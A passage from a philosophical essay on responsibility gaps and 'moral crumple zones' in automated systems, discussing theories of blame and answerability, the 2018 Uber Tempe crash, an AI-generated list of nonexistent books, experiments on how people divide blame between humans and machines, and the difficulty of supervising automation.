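Himmelreich considers a commander who sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs surrendering soldiers. She controlled whether the drone might bomb somebody, though not whether these particular soldiers died, since in slightly different conditions it would have acted differently. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who operates a machine that picks one of two captives at random and kills him. Nobody would excuse the killer on the grounds that the machine selected the victim.

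Blame seldom requires more than knowledge of a risk, though Matthias dismissed this kind of knowledge in a footnote. He wrote that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help to settle who is responsible. But a drunk driver who hits a cyclist is to blame even though he didn't know beforehand that he would hit anyone. A firm that launches robotaxis after finding that they sometimes misjudge long buses is in much the same position, and so is a clinic that sends out unchecked letters from an LLM that it knows will sometimes get a dose wrong. Both could have prevented the harm by acting differently beforehand, and both may be negligent.

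This objection narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Himmelreich accepts that someone can be responsible for taking a risk without deserving blame. If a mountain-rescue commander sends rangers after an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die, she has to answer for her decision, but she deserves blame only if it was negligent, reckless or something similar. Given Waymo's crash record, launching its cars looks like a reasonable risk. Someone would then be to blame for a particular crash only if there was a more specific lapse, such as leaving a known fault uncorrected. Without such a lapse, someone may die in a crash for which nobody is to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also allows that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

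The chapter is less convincing when it names the occupant of a self-driving car as the most obvious culprit because she knew such cars can hit cyclists. A robotaxi passenger has no influence over the software. Blaming her would make her a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person blamed for a system they had little control over. The firm is a much better candidate for blame because it can change the risk.

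### Many hands and companies

Other critics deny that machine learning is the source of the trouble. Political theorists have written since 1980 about the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that AI adds a technical opacity that gives individuals better excuses. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to distribute responsibility among many people.

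Philosophers draw opposite lessons from the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights that would have warned the captain. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats this as a problem of knowledge, in which several people were responsible and the difficulty was finding out how much each had contributed. The philosopher Philip Pettit thought something was missing even with the facts known. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts did not identify any individuals seriously enough at fault to receive a fitting penalty.

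In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under the leading theories and how much we should assign according to strong intuitions. This definition fits Pettit's reading. It implies that showing somebody was careless and deserves a little blame does not always close the gap. Suppose a driverless car kills a pedestrian because a tester skipped one case, a manager shortened a trial by a day and a supplier changed a sensor without mentioning it. Each deserves a reprimand, but the reprimands together seem too small for a death.

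The company itself might bear the responsibility that its individual members don't. Da Silva retells Pettit's example of an employee-owned firm in which a three-member committee must decide whether to cut pay to fund a safety measure. The cut needs a majority on each of three questions. Each member answers no to a different question, and so opposes the cut, but every question passes two to one and the cut is approved. Employees who feel wronged can't find a member who wanted it. Pettit concludes that the firm itself made the decision and can be responsible for it. A robotaxi company could approve a launch in the same way.

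Sparrow's test would rule out blaming companies, because it holds that only a being that can suffer can deserve blame, and a company can no more suffer than a drone can. Someone who wants to blame companies needs a different test, such as whether the agent can consider a criticism, change its conduct and make amends. A company can do all this through its staff, but a robotaxi cannot. However, a future machine might pass this test, which makes step 3 less secure.

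Matthias now also emphasises the role of companies. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". That makes the gap partly a problem of power, since a company can be responsible and still escape the consequences.

### Four gaps

Automation can take away other kinds of responsibility as well as the chance to blame someone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds, any one of which can be lost while the others remain.

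| Gap | What is missing | In a vehicle | With a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Two firms' software interacts in a way neither could reasonably have foreseen, and the car hits a cyclist | An agent misreads an instruction, in a way that careful testing had not revealed, and deletes a charity's records |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their conduct to one another | An owner cannot tell an injured passenger why the car braked on an empty road | A doctor cannot tell a patient why she accepted the diagnosis that an LLM suggested |
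| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to the public | A city approves robotaxis on the basis of a confidential analysis and cannot defend the approval to its residents | A benefits agency cannot tell a court why a contractor's LLM marked some claims for refusal |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Engineers work on a smoother ride, and nobody considers the ambulances that a stopped car may block | A team measures how much users like a chatbot's answers and never asks how it treats a suicidal teenager |

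The remedies differ too. Software that displays its reasons might help the doctor talk to her patient, but it would not make anyone blameworthy for an unforeseeable crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise proposals that treat a technical or legal fix for one gap as a fix for all of them. They propose designing for "meaningful human control", which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that its behaviour be traceable to someone who understands it.

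Da Silva doubts that the four gaps belong together, because they have different causes and closing the other three would not fix the mismatch in blame. He is right about that mismatch, but the fourth gap, in active responsibility, is more closely connected to the first, in culpability, than he allows. The team that never thought about suicidal teenagers should have done so, and if a teenager is harmed, we can blame the team for that neglect. Some apparent gaps in culpability may be failures of active responsibility that nobody has investigated yet.

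### Kiener's lorry driver

Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* argues that there is no gap because responsibility involves several practices besides blame, including asking people for their reasons. Maximilian Kiener (2025) develops a detailed theory of this practice in *AI and Responsibility*. He thinks harm done by AI leaves too many people responsible, and his opening example is Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny.

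By responsibility, Kiener means answerability. Answering differs from giving evidence as a witness, because the person has to say what good they saw in their conduct. According to Kiener, two conditions are together enough to make someone answerable for a harm:

1. The person caused the harm or contributed to it (the causation clause).
2. The person already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind (the obligation clause).

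Neither clause mentions fault, so he calls this "strict moral answerability". In his main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver meets both clauses because he caused the death and, like everyone who drives, has an obligation to guard against collisions. The parents may ask him to explain himself, and he owes them a reply, even if it is only that he did his best and the failure was beyond his control.

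Many philosophers would disagree. David Shoemaker defends the common view that people are answerable only for things that reflect their judgement, and this death does not reflect the driver's. Kiener responds with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when someone fails to do what they had a reason to do, that reason remains and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A father who can't take his children to the beach today, even for a good reason, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver had a reason to keep pedestrians safe, and the child died anyway. If he shrugged and said that it had nothing to do with him, he would show disrespect and add a further injury. Answering the parents is at least part of the next best thing. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but says the argument is not conclusive.

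Like strict liability in law, strict answerability does not require fault, but it concerns a duty to explain rather than punishment or payment.

Kiener then turns to driverless vehicles. When a driverless lorry hits a pedestrian, many people have helped to bring the accident about. In one of his examples, an engineer, Carol, writes software that speeds the vehicle up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the vehicle's owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the vehicle accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but Carol and Dan both contributed to it, so both satisfy the causation clause. Each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people contribute, although someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer.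 Someone whose faulty backup system would have caused the same crash, but never came into operation, is not answerable for the crash because they did not help cause it.

The obligation clause is also easy to meet, because engineers must build in safeguards, testers must try rare situations, regulators must keep rules up to date, and users must stay within the system's limits. If an LLM puts the wrong dose in a discharge letter, the same reasoning applies to the doctor who signed it, the manager who bought the software and the developers who tested its medical answers.

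Kiener calls the result responsibility abundance and presents it as a dilemma. Nobody can hold hundreds of people answerable in practice, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One way out is for a senior person to volunteer to answer. This gives everyone else permission to demand answers from that person, so singling them out is no longer unfair. Champagne and Tonkens had earlier suggested, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in this way by signing a "blank check" before a robot goes into use.

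Kiener may also have overstated the dilemma. He accepts that it can be appropriate to approach those with the greatest responsibility first, and that choice is not arbitrary. If a company can answer as a single organization, the family doesn't have to write to hundreds of employees. The greater danger is that the family will approach whoever is easiest to find, who in the hospital will usually be the doctor.

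### Whether an answer is enough

Kiener expects the objection that victims want someone to blame. He replies that once there is a fair system for answering for harm, it is unclear what blame would add, and that those who argue there is a responsibility gap must explain what blame is for. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that blame expresses the resentment of people who have been wronged, reinforces shared rules, discourages careless behaviour and helps to compensate victims.

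Suppose a driverless lorry kills a boy, and an inquiry finds that everyone took proper care. His mother cannot fairly blame anyone, but she could not fairly have blamed the lorry driver in Williams's example either, because he was not at fault. If resentment is appropriate only towards someone who did wrong, automation has not removed anyone she could rightly resent. Someone could still explain to her what happened and acknowledge that her son mattered. She may also receive compensation even though no one was at fault.

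She does lose something that Kiener's theory has trouble supplying. Williams's driver saw the boy and will probably think about him for the rest of his life, so a visit from him would mean something. A tester who ran a simulation two years earlier may be answerable under both clauses and feel almost nothing. Kiener rightly says that such a person can fittingly feel regret, but a duty to answer can't produce the feeling. A visit from the chief executive might help, or it might seem like public relations.

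Answerability is weakest at discouraging carelessness. If a company's press office can meet the duty to answer with two paragraphs of sympathy, that duty gives the company little reason to prevent the next crash. Kiener allows blame where the answers reveal fault, but this works only if the people asking can check the answers against test results and records of what the system did, and can impose some penalty when the answers are bad. People can then still be blamed for negligence, and where nobody was negligent, an honest answer may well be all that anyone is owed.

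### Whether a gap would be a problem

Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but says that "we need not be too concerned about them". Champagne quotes his reasoning in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* to attack it. Königs argues that these gaps do not give companies a reason to stop taking care, because a manufacturer, programmer or operator who was negligent, reckless or malicious is clearly blameworthy, however autonomous the machine. Gaps can arise only where the harm did not come from carelessness or malice, and in those cases blame could not have made anyone more careful because they were already being careful enough.

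In one of his two replies, Champagne argues that a responsibility gap that is not a problem is a contradiction in terms, like a calamity that bothers nobody. His reason is that being able to assign responsibility is good, and a gap is the absence of that good. But the absence of a good thing is a problem only where the thing was needed, and Königs argues that in these cases it wasn't. Champagne also says that the gap is a problem at least in the sense that the mind–body problem is one, which Königs could readily accept.

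His other reply is that a truly autonomous machine's decisions have no causal connection to its makers, so calling the makers negligent makes no sense. But he also writes that if a manufacturer had any input into a particular deed, the machine was not truly autonomous. Developers train, test and correct the software in today's cars and language models, so these systems are not truly autonomous by his definition. His argument therefore does not excuse Waymo or OpenAI, though it may apply to some future robot.

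Champagne does identify a practical difficulty for Königs. People usually infer negligence from a failure, as when a new bridge collapses. But if even a careful developer's system will sometimes fail, a failure alone proves little, and investigators have to find out what the developer knew and tested. A careless company may look just like an unlucky one, so Königs's argument depends on somebody being able to tell them apart.

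Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. Moral choices are often tragic, in that every option wrongs or fails someone. People cope by pretending the choice was not tragic, passing it to somebody else, or making it and living with the guilt. Delegating the choice to a machine could spare everyone that burden, but only if we don't look for someone to blame afterwards. For example, if a hospital has one intensive-care bed and two patients with equally good claims to it, letting software assign the bed means that no nurse has to live with having chosen who would die.

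That would benefit the nurse. But somebody had to decide which claims the software should count as equal, so part of the tragic choice has moved to a committee. Danaher's proposal works best when that committee has published its rule and the remaining options really are equal. The family of the patient who did not get the bed could then ask the committee to justify the rule without blaming anyone for the result. The proposal is much less attractive when one option was better and the hospital used the software to avoid saying so, because delegation would then hide a mistake that somebody should have had to defend.

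### Being responsible and being held responsible

These disputes continue partly because the philosophers start from different theories of responsibility. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the division to Peter Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. On the older view, a person is responsible because of certain facts about them, such as having had control, and others may hold them responsible only if those facts are true. Strawson reversed the order, putting practices of resentment, gratitude and forgiveness first. For him, to be responsible is to be a fitting target of those practices.

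Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by this test. Sparrow and Heather Roff start from facts about control and autonomy, find both missing, and conclude there is a gap. Himmelreich also starts from control but finds enough of it. Danaher is harder to place because he warned in 2016 of a "retribution gap" between people's desire to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it, which sounds like an argument from human reactions. Oimann and Tollon group him with Sparrow and Himmelreich because he says blame depends on whether an agent had the right capacities. Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from social practices, which can adapt to new technology, and neither believes there is a gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from practices and believes there is one.

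Seven authors are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense. If responsibility depends on control, a new machine can remove that control and leave no one responsible. If it depends on what people can fittingly expect of each other, they can change those expectations when a new machine arrives, for example by requiring robotaxi firms to meet bereaved families. Kiener draws on both approaches. His two clauses state facts about a person, but he supports them with how people react to a driver who shrugs off a child's death.

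Both starting points have problems. Someone who puts control first may have to tell a family that nobody is responsible, even though every firm involved is still in business and could answer their questions. Someone who puts practices first needs a way to explain how a practice can be wrong. Oimann and Tollon give the example of a society that began to hold young children morally responsible, but that would not make the children responsible. Followers of Strawson usually answer that a reaction such as blame must also be fitting, and whether it fits a safety driver or a doctor who signed a letter depends largely on what that person could have done.

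## When the nearest person takes the blame

### Moral crumple zones

When an automated system hurts someone, people often blame the pilot, driver or operator who was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the machine's reputation by shifting blame to the operator. It forms when people hold an operator responsible for an outcome she had only limited control over, and overlook others who had as much control or more.

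In a moral crumple zone, someone gets blamed although she doesn't meet the conditions for blame or deserves only part of it. This differs from a responsibility gap, where nobody meets those conditions. The two can occur together, for example when the public blames a safety driver for a crash that was nobody's fault. But a crumple zone can also hide a company's negligence, and then there is no gap, because the company deserves the blame.

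Scapegoating usually means picking a victim on purpose, as when a manager fires a junior employee to save himself. Elish argues that a crumple zone can form without anyone planning it. For decades, US aviation rules have made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for a flight, however much of it the software controls. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under these rules, if the pilot then can't make sense of the situation, only the pilot has failed.

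Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and let water drain away, and a backup supply failed because someone had left another valve closed after a test. The operators had no direct display of the water level, so they judged it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Two weeks later the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Yet managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

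Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving two junior pilots who had mostly flown highly automated aircraft in control. One pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The remedy is to push the nose down, but neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with his control stick. At very steep angles the stall warning also stopped, and it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. French investigators included the warnings and the crew's training among the causes, while American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

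The operators made serious mistakes in both cases, so the problem was more that they got too much blame than that the wrong people were blamed. Operators don't always take the blame, however. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits were against its manufacturer. Elish points out that the public learned of these accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. Operators are more likely to become a crumple zone in the first days after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has examined the code.

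### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

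| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
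| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognised an emergency |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually |

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

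Before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, the engineers had also limited how its software could respond to an emergency. If avoiding a crash required sudden, hard braking, the software waited one second before braking, without alerting the driver. Uber said the delay prevented violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The software then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

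The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's software disabled it whenever the software was driving. Uber did this because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, and its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Still, Uber's engineers solved both problems within nine months of the crash and left the Volvo system on while Uber's software was driving.

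Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her last glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five, and she started to steer only 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. But according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee.

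Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then removed the second, which let it run more cars with the same staff, and gave the remaining operator a tablet that simplified note-taking. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but managers seldom checked the video unless someone had reported a problem. In the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the company's ban on phones. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos. The division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager.

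The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that Vasquez failed to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to deal with their growing complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, so its finding of probable cause is not a verdict, and US law bars lawyers from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages.

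Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Polk, the chief prosecutor of a neighbouring county. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB finished its investigation, she wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to the local prosecutors to consider other charges, and a grand jury later indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide.

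In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that after Uber put her in the car alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when". According to NHPR, the prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

### What each party could control and know

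Vasquez could have prevented the death. At 45 mph, a driver who took two seconds to react and then braked as hard as police estimated the car could on that road would have stopped in about 205 feet. Herzberg was 350 feet away when the software detected her, and Vasquez had a clear view of her from then on. Vasquez could therefore have noticed her only three and a half seconds before the impact, when the car was about 217 feet away, and still stopped in time. NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that they could see much better there than in the video the public saw, which makes the road look very dark.

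She also met the knowledge condition, because Uber had trained her to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks and had told her not to use a phone. Anyone who watches a machine work well for hours will find it hard to stay alert (the next section covers the research). That would be a strong excuse if her mind had wandered while she was facing the road, but it is a weaker one for putting a phone within view before the trip and repeatedly looking down at it. As with the driver who knows she has epilepsy, the earlier choice makes her responsible even if she had little control in the last second. If her lawyers were right about the work messages, Uber deserves a larger share of the blame, but she still shouldn't have been reading them.

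Uber met both conditions too. It could have kept the second operator, watched more of the videos, tested at lower speeds, or made the Volvo brakes work alongside its software before putting the cars on public roads. After the crash it did all of these things or something close to them. Uber also knew that its software wasn't designed to account for jaywalkers, and it relied on operators it had trained to handle them. It had caught 18 operators using phones, so it had good evidence that some of them weren't watching.

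Arizona's government also had control, since it could have required a safety plan before allowing the tests. It probably knew less than Uber about the particular dangers, although it hadn't asked about them. Herzberg could have waited for the car to pass or walked to the crosswalk 380 feet away. But the drugs may have affected her judgement, and a brick pattern on the central strip looked like a footpath, although signs forbade people to cross. She also mainly put herself at risk.

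Vasquez therefore deserved blame for repeatedly looking away when she was the only person who could stop the car, but not for the software's errors, the disabled brakes or the decision to leave her there alone. The Tempe crash fits Elish's concept in that several parties deserved blame but only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The fit is imperfect because she had enough control to save Herzberg's life. Uber had to stop testing in Arizona, but no court decided whether its managers had been negligent. There was no responsibility gap, since both Vasquez and Uber had failed to take ordinary care.

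### A reading list of invented books

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. One of the nonexistent books was a climate novel called *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly by Isabel Allende. A freelance writer had produced the list for King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. He told the news site 404 Media that he had used AI without checking the results, and he took full responsibility. King Features stopped working with him. The Sun-Times said its newsroom had neither written nor approved the supplement.

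The writer meets both conditions for blame more clearly than Vasquez does. Nobody required him to use a language model, whereas Vasquez had no say over the software, the brakes or the staffing. He also could have looked up 15 titles in a few minutes, and he faced no emergency. Much the same is true of a lawyer who decides to use a chatbot and files its invented citations with a court.

Choosing the tool doesn't make him responsible for everything that followed. King Features sold the list without catching the errors, and two newspapers printed it under their own names. An editor who had searched for a few of the books would have found the problem, and readers reasonably assume that someone checks. The publishers deserve blame for printing work they hadn't checked, even though the writer apologized. The language model's developer also knew that such systems invent plausible titles, but it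 had less control over this list than the writer or the editors did.

Elish's concept fits better when an employer chooses the model and decides how much time people have to check it. Suppose a hospital introduces software that drafts discharge letters and then expects each doctor to sign twice as many per shift. If a doctor misses a wrong dose in one, her signature makes her the obvious person to blame, but her managers set the pace and could have allowed more time. To judge whether she is a moral crumple zone, an investigator would need to know how long she had for each letter, what she could check it against, and whether she could refuse to use the software without losing her job.

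### Experiments on blame

Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents, so it can't show how often people blame operators too much. Psychologists have tested this by describing crashes to volunteers and varying who was driving. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, as in the Tempe crash, participants blamed the machine less.

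Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* looked at handoffs, in which the software tells a person to take over. He asked 30 people eligible for US jury service to read 16 short reports of crashes that followed a handoff. They rated fault from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"), and the average was 12.5. The average barely changed when he asked new groups of 30 to choose between the driver and the AI's developers (12.5) or between the driver and the company (15.4). In a further group of 35, it made no difference whether he asked about blame, cause or legal liability. Avery calls this tendency to blame the driver "fumble bias".

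These crash ratings alone do not prove a bias. The person was driving in every story, sometimes for half an hour or more after the handoff, and it may be fair to blame a driver who has had that long to settle in. The scale also let participants blame one party more only by blaming the other less, although both could be fully to blame.

Avery's second experiment is more convincing because it included a comparison with a human adviser. He told 130 people about a judge who set bail at $40,000 for a Black defendant when $5,000 would have been more usual. Half read that the judge had followed an AI's recommendation, and half read that he had followed a human expert's. On a scale of blame from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser), the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the expert. The judge had the same duty to review the case in both versions, but he received more of the blame when his adviser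 was an AI.

Avery suggests that this happens because people think a machine lacks the capacity to act morally. If so, participants were partly right, since a machine can't deserve blame. But they would be wrong to give the judge all of the machine's share, because some of it belongs to the people who built or bought the software. Avery did not give participants the option of blaming those people in the bail case.

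He did find that information could make a difference. In a follow-up with 80 people, half also read about research showing that handoffs put the human at a disadvantage. Their average was 49.4, almost an even split, compared with 38.3 for the others. But the experiment was small, and a jury would also hear a lawyer argue the opposite. Those who read about the research were also told plainly that handoffs set people up to fail, so some may have given the answer they thought he wanted.

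Other experiments have found that people blame machines more harshly than human drivers. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 325 people in China read about a partly automated car that killed a pedestrian. On a 10-point scale, participants gave the driver 7.4 for blame when the driver had caused the crash, and gave the automated system and its manufacturer 7.9 when the system had caused it. A new experiment presented 259 people with a scenario in which a supermarket's vehicle killed a pedestrian on the pavement after swerving to avoid a car that had suddenly changed lanes. Participants gave a human driver 5.2 for blame, and gave a fully automated vehicle and its manufacturer 6.7.

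Chu and colleagues also asked two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same questions. In the supermarket story, both models blamed the automated vehicle more, and GPT-4 showed the larger difference (6.7 against 3.8). In the earlier story, only GPT-4 did. Both models date from 2023 or before, and OpenAI replaced them long ago, so the results may not hold for current models.

The harsher ratings for machines may be justified, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge. Participants were rating a manufacturer along with its system, and a manufacturer can spend years preparing for a sudden lane change, while a human driver has about a second to react. But the other car caused this crash, and nothing in the story suggests that the manufacturer had been careless. If participants blamed the manufacturer simply because it had built the vehicle, they over-blamed it, much as others over-blame a safety driver.

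The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Chu and colleagues compared stories about separate crashes, in which either a person or a machine was at fault or had bad luck. Awad and Avery asked people to divide the blame for a single crash between a person and a machine that had shared control. A machine that drives alone therefore tends to get more blame than a person would for the same accident. But when a person could have stepped in and didn't, much of the blame shifts to that person.

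Blaming the nearest person gives companies a bad incentive. If a car has nobody at the wheel, the public will blame the company when it crashes. The company may avoid some of that blame by putting a person in the driver's seat, even one with little chance of preventing a crash. Juries do not always put all the blame on the driver. In the Benavides case in 2025, a Florida jury put a third of the fault on Tesla for a crash in which the driver had been reaching for his phone. But a company that expects most of the blame to fall on its drivers has less reason to find out whether they can prevent crashes.

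## Why people supervise automated driving badly

### Bainbridge's ironies

A person in the driver's seat can prevent a crash only if the automation leaves them a job that people can do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why it often doesn't in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. One irony is that engineers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, then depend on those same operators for the most difficult work.

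She begins by arguing that engineers automate the tasks they understand well enough to program and leave the rest to the operator. Nobody chose these leftover tasks to suit a person, and they include emergencies. In a level 2 car, the software follows a clear lane on a dry motorway, and the driver has to take over where roadworks have erased the markings.

Automation also removes the practice people need for these tasks. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and the job now needs more skill than usual because something has probably gone wrong.

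Between emergencies, the operator has to watch for failures that hardly ever happen. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something uneventful for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can detect failures, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Checking the computer's decisions is harder still if the company installed the computer because it makes decisions better and faster than the operator. The operator can then judge only whether the results look acceptable.

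She suggested that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely intervene. Car makers sell driver assistance to people with no extra training.

Most drivers still steer by hand on part of every trip, so they probably lose their skills more slowly than the plant operators Bainbridge described. But drivers have far less time to respond, because most emergencies on the road develop within seconds. Bainbridge thought people could shut down a plant by hand if it could safely run for several minutes while they worked out what was wrong. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

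### Vigilance, complacency and mode confusion

Drivers who supervise software can fail in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events, falls over time. After an hour on an empty motorway, a driver may be looking straight ahead and still be slow to notice that the lorry in front has stopped. Cummings told Physics Today that her team put people in a driving simulator for four hours and measured their brain activity, which dropped after about 20 minutes on average.

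The drop in brain activity occurred even when people drove the simulated car themselves, so automation can't be the whole cause. Long, dull drives are tiring either way. However, a driver who stops paying attention while steering soon feels the car drift, and lane-keeping software removes that reminder. Lower brain activity is only an indirect sign of danger, since a drowsy driver may still brake in time.

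Complacency means checking a system less because it has worked well so far. It depends on trust more than tiredness, so a driver can be complacent two minutes into a journey. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the insurers' research body IIHS, describes a study that found something like this. People who drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control were more likely to look at or pick up a phone when the system was on, and the tendency grew substantially as they got used to it. They did not text more often, though.

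A later month-long study used Volvos that could also steer. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, one of the study's three groups was distracted more than 30% of the time with the system on. This group was about as distracted in the first two weeks as in the last two, so growing trust doesn't explain everything. Some people may see assistance as permission to do something else. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and they may pick quieter roads where a glance away is less dangerous.

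In mode confusion, the person is wrong about what the machine is doing or who is in control. Cummings, who encountered the problem as a navy pilot, told Physics Today that one person a month died on average in the three years she flew F-18s, and she attributes all of these deaths to problems between pilots and their computers. Drivers can become confused in the same way, because pressing the accelerator briefly overrides the assistance in some cars but switches it off in others. Even an alert driver watching the road in an unfamiliar hire car might accelerate past a lorry, lift her foot and wait for the car to slow behind the next vehicle, unaware that the assistance is no longer controlling its speed.

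These failures matter most when the software misses something serious. Cummings's team drove several recent car models towards an inflatable dummy at 40 mph, with driver assistance on and no hands on the wheel. After a couple of hundred runs, they concluded that one system now on sale could not reliably detect a pedestrian. Drivers would soon stop trusting a system that missed everyone, but one that stops for most pedestrians is in one respect more dangerous, because each success gives the driver another reason to look away.

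### How long a takeover takes

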